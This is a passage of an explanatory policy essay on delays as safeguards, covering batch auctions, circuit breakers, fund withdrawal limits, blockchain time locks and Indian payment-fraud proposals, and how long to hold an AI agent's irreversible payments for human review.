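The switch came at the start of the pandemic, which disrupted markets everywhere, so Indriawan and colleagues matched each share with a similar South Korean one and left February to April out of their main comparison. In that comparison, losses to faster or better-informed traders rose by 36.4% and total costs by 5.1%. Market makers' other costs and profits fell by 10.9%, perhaps because they no longer had to hold unwanted shares until the next batch. The two effects cancelled out for less popular shares, so the old delay had neither helped nor hurt investors in them.

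Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared the same switch with Hong Kong and reached the opposite conclusion, that continuous trading brought narrower spreads and more stable prices. The company makes its money from continuous trading, and the share-by-share match with South Korea seems the better method, but a single switch during a pandemic can't settle the matter. Ge and Yang's *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for caution, because in its model batch auctions improve liquidity but make prices more volatile.

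Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch. Exchanges earn fees on volume, and races generate a lot of it, so an exchange has little reason to process orders in batches even if investors would gain. A ticket seller likewise has little reason to stop shopping agents from racing for a few cheap seats, since it sells every seat anyway. It could easily collect orders for a minute and draw lots, which would remove the advantage of a faster agent with almost no inconvenience to anyone else.

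### Halts and withdrawal limits that people see coming

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too far, to give investors time to think. China introduced one for its whole stock market in January 2016. A 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market hit both limits. On 7 January, it hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the index fell to the second limit in about two minutes, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

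Investors had reason to sell quickly. Suppose an investor needs cash by the end of the day. Selling now in a falling market would cost her 1%, while being unable to sell would cost her 8%, because she would have to borrow at short notice. She does better to sell once the chance of a closure exceeds one in eight. Her sale pushes the index down and raises that chance, so another investor who was waiting for it to reach one in six now sells too. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, so nobody who still wanted to sell after the first halt could safely wait.

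*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the prospect of a trading halt can make one more likely even when everybody behaves rationally. In the paper's model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. The optimists could not sell during a halt if bad news arrived, so they have to pay down their loans before it begins. The pessimists then set the price, which is lower. As the market approaches the limit that triggers a halt, volatility and trading rise sharply, making a halt more likely. The paper's data support these predictions.

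MIT Sloan reports that Chen began the work after wondering whether the market had needed to stop so often during "a major fundamental shock". A fifteen-minute trading halt won't improve a company's prospects if they really have worsened.

The evidence from China mostly agrees. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a few shares that rose to their daily maximum price during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of that maximum grew sixfold when the index came within 3% of a halt threshold. That sample is small, though, and China's market had many individual investors and two badly spaced halt thresholds, so these findings don't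 show that every circuit breaker does harm. A halt can be useful when the cause is a faulty program, because somebody can switch it off in fifteen minutes.

Limits on withdrawals can cause the same rush. American money market funds hold short-term loans to companies and governments, and investors treat them much like bank accounts. A 2014 reform let certain funds charge for withdrawals, or suspend them for up to ten business days, if the assets they could quickly turn into cash fell below 30% of the total. The regulator wanted to stop runs, in which investors withdraw because they expect others to.

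A fund with 40% in such assets could pay out about 14% of its money before reaching the threshold. One with 32% would reach it after paying out less than 3%, because (32 − 3) ÷ (100 − 3) is just under 30%. Funds had to publish the percentage daily, so a large investor could see how close each fund was to the threshold and had a strong reason to leave the second fund first.

Over two weeks in March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in the funds for large institutions. The economists Lei Li, Yi Li and colleagues found that withdrawals accelerated as a fund's liquid assets fell toward the 30% threshold. Some investors would have left anyway, because demand for cash was high that month and a fund short of liquid assets is worrying even without a limit on withdrawals. But no fund suspended withdrawals, so the possibility alone seems to have made the run worse. In 2023 the regulator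 removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals and stopped tying fees to the 30% threshold.

In both cases, the delay began at a published threshold, and people could avoid it by acting sooner. The three-day wait on a home loan doesn't have this problem, because a borrower can't escape it by signing earlier. A bank's hold on a suspicious payment is less prone to it, because a fraudster can't easily tell which payments will be held. AI agents would probably strengthen the magnet effect. Few company treasurers check a fund's liquid assets every day, but an agent managing a company's cash could check a hundred funds each morning and withdraw from any whose liquid assets had fallen to 33%. If many companies used agents with similar instructions, a fund could lose most of its money in an hour.

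### Time locks on blockchains

Programs on a blockchain can lend, exchange and hold large sums without a company running them. The holders of a special token often vote on changes to the program. A time lock is a second program that holds an approved change before it takes effect, as a gate does with a payment. In a typical design:

1. Someone publishes the exact code of a proposed change.
2. Token holders vote.
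3. If they approve it, the time lock records the change and the earliest time at which it can run.
4. During the wait, anybody can inspect the code, and users who dislike it can take their money out.
5. After the wait, anyone can trigger the change, unless somebody with the power to cancel it has done so.

The time lock is the only account that can alter the main program, so nobody can go around it, however urgent the reason.

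Compound is a lending program that rewards its users with tokens. At the end of September 2021, an approved update contained a mistake that made the program give some users far too many. People noticed within hours, but nobody had the power to stop the payments. Any correction needed about seven days: two before voting, three for the vote and two in the time lock. Tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens had already gone out when, on 3 October, somebody triggered a routine function that moved another batch, worth more than $60 million, into the faulty part of the program.

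The faulty update had gone through the same seven-day delay without anyone finding the mistake, and the delay then held up the repair. An emergency stop would have posed very different risks from the update, because it would only have paused payments, while the update changed how the program paid out money. Compound already let a small group pause some of its other functions immediately. Extending that power to reward payments would have limited the loss without letting anyone rewrite the program quickly.

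In April 2022 an attacker submitted proposals to Beanstalk, a program that issued a digital currency. One would transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, and another offered a donation to Ukraine. The rules allowed an emergency change after one day if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. Nobody stopped the proposals during that day. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion in digital currencies and used them to get the necessary votes, approve the transfer, collect the money and repay the loan, all in a single transaction lasting seconds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million.

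The delay was in the wrong place, between the proposal and the vote, when the proposal had almost no support and looked like many others that go nowhere. By the time users had reason for alarm, no waiting time remained. A day between the vote and the transfer would have given Beanstalk's users a clear warning. A rule that only tokens held for a day could vote would also have stopped this attack, because the attacker had to repay the loan within the same transaction.

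A delay worked in a later dispute at Compound. In July 2024 a group of token holders narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a fund they had designed. Opponents called it a takeover. While the transfer waited in the time lock, the two sides negotiated a different plan and the proposer cancelled the transfer. The delay worked because the vote had alerted everyone and somebody had the power to cancel, neither of which was true during Beanstalk's one-day wait.

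AI could make such delays more useful. A day is little time for volunteers to read unfamiliar code, but an AI agent can read every pending proposal within minutes and warn people if one would transfer all the funds. Somebody still has to run the agent and respond to its warning. Attackers can also use the same models to check whether a hidden flaw would be detected before they publish a proposal.

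### Limits on how often prices may change

From 2011, Austria let petrol stations raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though they could cut them at any time. Germany adopted a similar rule in 2026. One aim was to make prices easier to follow, since a driver who sees a price at ten in the morning knows it won't go up before noon.

It is less clear that the rule makes petrol cheaper on average. Because a station can't raise its price again until the next day, it has reason to set a high one at noon in case its costs go up, and to be more careful about cutting it afterwards. But drivers who learn to fill up in the late morning put pressure on stations to charge less then. Research on the Austrian rule has not settled which effect is larger.

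In a 2023 paper, the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Some changed their prices within hours and others only once a week. The fastest retailers had the lowest prices for the same products, but Brown and MacKay argue that the difference in speed raises prices at all of the retailers, by about 5% on average in their model.

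A small invented example shows why. Two shops sell similar medicines that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells

`24 − 2 × its own price + the other shop's price`

packs a day. If both set their prices at the same moment, neither can do better than €8. Now suppose one shop sets its price once a week and the other can respond within the hour. The slow shop knows that if it cuts its price, the fast one will cut too, so it would gain few customers.

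| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price |
|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same moment | €8.00 | €8.00 |
| One can respond within the hour | €8.57 | €8.14 |

The fast shop charges less than the other, as in the real data, but both charge more than before. Both also earn more, without making any agreement that a competition authority could prosecute.

On this account, the Austrian rule slows the wrong price changes, because a station can still match a rival's cut within minutes, and the expectation of a quick match discourages the cut. Requiring every shop to change its prices at the same moment once a day would remove the advantage of speed, much as batches do on an exchange. The requirement would have to apply to all shops, because slowing only those that used AI agents could create the same difference in speed between them and their rivals, and prices might go up.

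Even a rule that applied to everyone would have drawbacks. A shop that mistyped a price would have to sell at that price until the next day, and one with too many ripe strawberries on Saturday afternoon couldn't mark them down. An exception for price cuts would let the shop discount the strawberries, but it would also let sellers quickly match each other's cuts again.

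## Choosing the length and scope of a delay for agents

Suppose a company supplies an agent that pays invoices for small businesses. The agent occasionally pays a forged invoice or adds a zero to the amount, and the money is hard to get back. The provider could hold each payment for a while before it goes out. To decide whether this is worthwhile, the provider, or a regulator writing a rule for all such agents, could work through six steps:

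1. List the acts that are hard to undo.
2. Name who will check them during the wait.
3. Estimate how fast those people find errors.
4. Set the length.
5. Write the exceptions.
6. Fix a date for reviewing the rule.

If nobody will check the payments during the delay, the provider can skip it, because waiting would only make the payments late. This procedure is for delays meant to catch mistakes, not for those that give other people time, such as a layoff notice period.

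### Which acts to hold and who checks them

Some developers sort an agent's acts by whether anyone can undo them. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, the developer labels each type of act. Scrolling a page is always reversible, uploading a file never is, and clicking a button may or may not be, since it could open a menu or place an order. For the uncertain acts, an AI model decides whether a person has to approve. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts acts into five classes, and by default its gate asks for approval before acts in three of them. The paper does not treat reversibility as a substitute for limits based on severity, because even an act that someone can later remedy may do serious harm first.

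A delay should apply to actions whose consequences nobody can undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file on one computer does not retract a release that has already gone out. The actions delayed for a payment agent should therefore include changes to a supplier's bank details. Such a change moves no money and takes a second to reverse, but until somebody notices it, every payment to that supplier may go to a fraudster. The agent can match invoices to orders and draft payments without delay.

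Whoever checks a payment needs enough information to recognise a mistake and the power to stop the payment. A customer's bookkeeper knows which suppliers the business uses, while the provider's fraud team can see when the same new account appears on invoices to thirty customers. The rule should make one of them responsible for the check, or each may assume the other has done it.

### How fast people find errors

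The best way to estimate how long a delay should be is to count how long past errors went unnoticed. Software developers have done this for attacks on packages, the ready-made code they build programs from. Many projects install new versions automatically, so an attacker who takes over a popular package can reach thousands of projects within hours. Some developers now wait a few days before installing anything new. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, reports that William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that in eight, the attacker had less than a week to reach users, so a seven-day wait would have avoided most of the attacks.

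Ten cases give only a rough estimate. If the true share were 60%, a sample of ten would still contain eight or more about one time in six. The count also has to separate different kinds of error, because some take longer to discover than others. Datadog, a software monitoring company, notes that a wait does not protect against code that is insecure by accident, because such flaws can remain in published packages long after any wait has ended. A bookkeeper may spot an extra zero on an invoice the same afternoon, but a forged invoice may go unnoticed until the real supplier asks for its money a month later.

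When choosing how long to delay an agent's payments, a provider should measure how long it takes somebody to stop one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers measure how long staff take to review and fix a problem after monitoring software has correctly flagged it. If software flags a forged invoice in two minutes and the bookkeeper reads the alert nine hours later, the provider should count the nine hours.

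### The best length

A simple model shows how these estimates determine the wait. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes out, *r* the rate at which people find errors, and *k* the cost of an hour's delay. If the chance of finding a remaining error is the same in every hour, waiting *d* hours gives

`benefit = pL(1 − e^(−rd))`

`cost = kd`

The next moment of waiting is worth pLr·e^(−rd) an hour, which shrinks as fewer errors remain to be found. The provider should release the payment when this has fallen to *k*, so the best wait is

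`d = ln(pLr ÷ k) ÷ r`, if pLr is greater than k, and otherwise zero

In an invented example, 0.2% of payments are wrong and each wrong one loses $2,000, so the expected loss is $4 a payment. The checkers find half of the errors within six hours, which makes *r* about 0.116 an hour (ln 2 ÷ 6). Each hour of delay costs five cents a payment, so the best wait is about 19 hours.

| Wait | Loss avoided per payment | Cost of delay | Net gain |
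|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $2.00 | $0.30 | $1.70 |
| 12 hours | $3.00 | $0.60 | $2.40 |
| 19 hours | $3.55 | $0.95 | $2.60 |
| 24 hours | $3.75 | $1.20 | $2.55 |
| 72 hours | $4.00 | $3.60 | $0.40 |

Holding payments for a full day gives up only five cents, so the provider can choose a length that customers will remember. Holding them for three days loses most of the gain.

The formula also determines which payments to delay. If a wrong payment loses only $50, the best wait is zero, because the first hour of waiting saves about one cent and costs five. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting saves more than it costs only when the possible loss exceeds about $216, so the provider might exempt payments under $200.

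The speed of checking has a less obvious effect:

| Time to find half of the errors | Best wait | Net gain per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 hours | $3.64 |
| 6 hours | 19 hours | $2.60 |
| 24 hours | 29 hours | $0.82 |
| 48 hours | 10 hours | $0.04 |
| 72 hours | None | $0 |

As checking slows down, the best wait first gets longer and then drops to zero. If nobody checks, *r* is zero and any delay adds cost without catching errors. A provider whose checkers need a day to find half of the errors would gain $1.78 per payment by cutting that time to six hours, far more than it could by adjusting the wait.

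### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the cost of the checkers' time. If checking costs more than $2.60 per payment, the provider loses money even with the best waiting period.

It also assumes that people would find every error eventually. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a similar curve for the chance that a reviewer misses an AI's mistake, but its curve depends on hours of review work and levels off above zero, because review may never catch some errors. If no checker could detect half of the wrong payments, the best wait in the example would fall from 19 hours to 13.

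**Overloaded reviewers.** Bartolucci and Vivo also show that when work piles up, it is rational for reviewers to check only the riskier items and to spend less time on each. A rush of payments therefore lowers *r* just when there are more errors to find. As the table shows, a longer wait stops helping if checking becomes slow enough. The provider would do better to add checkers or have the agent propose fewer payments.

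A fraudster who knows that payments wait 19 hours can time a forged invoice so that the agent proposes the payment at 6 p.m. on Friday and sends it at 1 p.m. on Saturday, before the bookkeeper is back. The wait should include enough working hours for somebody to review the payment. The $200 limit for skipping the wait should also apply to each payee's monthly total, so that a fraudster can't avoid the wait by splitting a large payment into small ones.

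**Harm from acting late.** The cost of delay often jumps at a deadline instead of rising by five cents an hour. If a bill is due in 12 hours and the late fee is $40, the best wait is just under 12 hours, which gives up 20 cents of the net gain to avoid the fee. *FinalityBench* (2026) tested agents on simulated payment tasks in which reports of the outcome arrive late or conflict. In 86% of tasks, the reference solution took an irreversible step before the outcome was settled. In some of these tasks, an early version of the solution refunded the customer when it should have shipped the goods before the deadline and let the money arrive afterwards.

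Customers who dislike a mandatory delay may switch to an agent provider in a country that doesn't require one, and the least careful customers may switch first. A regulator can limit this by requiring banks to impose the delay, since a payment from a local account must pass through a bank whichever agent proposed it.

### Exceptions and a review date

Before writing exceptions, the provider should try to reduce the time lost to waiting. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the held act, letting the agent continue with the rest, and checking the dependent steps again before they run. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the same time saving. If an agent has five hours of other work to do on a task, an answer that arrives after three hours causes no delay, and one that arrives after eight delays the task by three hours. An agent that asks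 early therefore needs fewer exceptions.

Acts that somebody has already checked are an obvious exception. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes delays of a fixed length, delays that depend on a measurement, and delays that last until another agent acknowledges the act. A payment rule could combine the first and last types by holding a payment for 19 hours or until the bookkeeper approves it, whichever comes first.

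Delays also commonly exempt trusted recipients. Willison (2026) notes that the package tools pnpm and Yarn let developers exempt packages they trust from the wait. This reduces the burden considerably, but an attacker then knows which packages to target. For payments, a fraudster could become a known payee by first sending a small, plausible invoice. A payee's exemption should start only after, say, three months of undisputed payments, and end if the bank details change.

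Urgent acts are harder to exempt. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a wait delays a trusted developer's urgent fix as long as an attacker's update, and that waiting does not itself identify malicious code. Sonatype sells software that screens packages, but the objection is sound. A named person should be able to release an urgent payment early after checking it, and the provider should count these early releases. If people release a third of payments early, the wait is probably too long or applies to too many payments.

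The review date should be late enough for the provider to collect the errors it needs to judge the delay. At 10,000 payments a month, the system in the example would make about 120 wrong payments in six months, and a 19-hour wait should stop about 107 of them. If it has stopped only 60, the checkers are slower than the provider assumed or the errors are harder to see. At 500 payments a month, the system would make only six errors in that time, so a small provider would need to pool its records with others.

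A regulator's rule should expire unless somebody renews it. *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, recommends this for AI rules in general. It cites a 2004 American law that barred most rules protecting passengers on commercial spaceflights until a set date, while companies gained experience. Congress first set that date for 2012 but has repeatedly postponed it. An expiry date works better if the law also specifies what evidence the regulator must publish before then.

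### Caps, reversals, confirmation and insurance

A delay is only one way to reduce the $4 expected loss on each payment. The effects below are invented, except for that of the 19-hour wait, which comes from the model.

| Safeguard | Effect | Expected loss left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-hour wait | People stop 89% of errors | $0.45 | $0.95 of delay, plus the checkers' time |
| $500 cap | No error loses more than $500 | $1.00 | Larger bills need another route |
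| Right to recall payments | The customer recovers 80% | $0.80 | Suppliers can't rely on money they have received |
| Human confirmation | The customer catches 70% of errors | $1.20 | Her attention for every payment |
| Insurance | The insurer repays the loss | $4.00 | A premium that also covers the insurer's costs |

**Caps** work immediately and need no reviewer, so they work well against an amount with an extra zero. They help less when an agent makes many small mistakes, unless they also limit the daily total. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper about military agents, extends the idea beyond money with an "irreversibility budget". Each act gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent has to stop and ask a person once the total reaches a limit. Ordinary work goes ahead without delay, but somebody has to choose the scores, and a single disastrous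 act may fit within the budget.

A delay can be much shorter if the action can be reversed. If customers could recover 80% of a wrong payment, the best wait would fall from 19 hours to about five. Inside a company's own computers, software can save a copy before each destructive act, as *Parallax* (2026) proposes. This can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo an email that a customer has read. The paper acknowledges that it can't guarantee reversal of effects outside those computers, and recommends human approval for actions with irreversible effects.

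**Confirmation** takes as long as the person needs to answer. The difficulty is deciding how often to ask. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of a review against the expected harm from an unreviewed act, and assumes that errors spread into later acts. In its example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of acts when the harm is about a third of the cost of a review, and almost all acts when the harm is four-fifths of that cost. A provider that compares harm and review cost one payment at a time will therefore ask too seldom if the agent builds on its own earlier mistakes. Confirmation fails when a fraudster has deceived the person who answers.

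**Insurance** suits losses too small to justify a wait, though it doesn't prevent the error. A $50 mistake in one of every 500 payments costs an average of ten cents per payment, and a provider could refund the $50 each time.

These safeguards work best together. The payment agent could have a daily cap, hold payments to new accounts until the bookkeeper approves them, and refund small errors without argument.

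### India's proposed one-hour delay

India compared several of these safeguards for bank payments in general, whether or not an agent makes them. The country had 2.8 million reported digital payment frauds in 2025, worth about 229 billion rupees, or about 82,000 rupees each, according to Rediff's *RBI Suggests Lagged Credit and 'Kill Switch' to Fight Payment Fraud* (2026). In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) suggested a one-hour delay on transfers above 10,000 rupees.

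The Reserve Bank of India's proposed one-hour delay on transactions above ₹10,000 would mainly have covered payments to new payees by individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships (Outlook Business, *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud*). The payer could have cancelled during the hour (Moneylife, *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards*). The central bank argued that a delay "breaks the fraudster's psychological control" (quoted in *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay on Large Digital Payments to Combat Fraud*).

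In November the central bank dropped the compulsory hour. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that the new draft would let customers nominate a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount they choose. If that person didn't approve within an hour, their bank would cancel the transfer. Under the April plan, a victim still on the phone to the fraudster could let the hour pass and lose the money, whereas these transfers would need approval from somebody the fraudster may not have reached.

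The new plan also reaches fewer payments. It is voluntary, so people who don't expect to be deceived may never sign up, and it excludes transfers through UPI, India's widely used instant-payment system. The draft's other customer controls, which MK describes in *RBI draft*, include caps per payment, payee and day, and a "Stop Switch" that blocks all new payments the customer starts. A customer could use the caps to limit an AI agent's spending, as long as the agent can't change them. Most of the draft would take effect in July 2027.

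From January 2027, fraud victims who lose up to 50,000 rupees can also recover up to 85% of the loss, to a maximum of 25,000 rupees, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *RBI ने बनाए नए नियम* (2026). They can do this once in a lifetime, even if they were careless. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that banks must remain responsible for preventing fraud even when customers have more control. Otherwise, a bank could blame a victim for not having set a cap.

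India never tried the one-hour delay, so its withdrawal doesn't show that it would have failed.

### Proposals to slow AI by law

Several American bills would slow AI in some way, but they mostly concern its development or emergencies. Neither of the following two would require a wait before each purchase or payment, which could give a bookkeeper time to check an invoice. In December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker announced a bill that his *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* describes as the first of its type. News reports called its measures "speed limits". It would require transparency from developers of the most advanced AI and limit their computing resources, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A federal bill from July would require developers to keep the ability to shut down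 their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026).

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act could let agents do more. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would let people appoint an agent to shop or manage accounts on covered platforms on the same terms as a human user. Providers would have to register and certify that they meet the bill's duties. The EU's proposed choice of confirmation levels is closer to a delay on individual purchases, but it lasts only until the shopper answers.

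The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue for early regulation of shopping agents in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*. They value the time between choosing something and receiving it, which can bring pleasure and anticipation. Yet they propose an off button, standard disclosures, a right to move one's data between agents, and expiry dates on any legislation, but not a compulsory wait. An off button lets shoppers slow down for purchases such as gifts without delaying routine ones such as washing powder.

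Opponents think that existing rules already slow agents too much. Clemens wants regulators to update rules written for transactions that people start themselves, though he also wants shoppers to keep their right to dispute an agent's errors. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that regulators who act early give up the chance to learn from experience. This objection is weaker against a short wait with an expiry date than against a permanent rule, and an irreversible payment also closes off options. But the objection does apply to choosing the length of the wait. A regulator who assumes that people find half of the errors in six hours, when they really take three days, would impose a 19-hour wait where the best wait is zero.

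The center prefers rules that set a result and leave the method to companies. For example, a regulator could require providers to stop 85% of wrong payments above a certain size. A provider whose checkers find half of the remaining errors every hour could then release payments after about three hours, while one whose checkers need six hours to find half would have to hold them for about 16. This would give each provider a reason to check faster instead of waiting longer. The regulator would need a count of errors that doesn't come only from the provider, because a provider that overlooks half of its wrong payments would appear to stop a larger share than it does.
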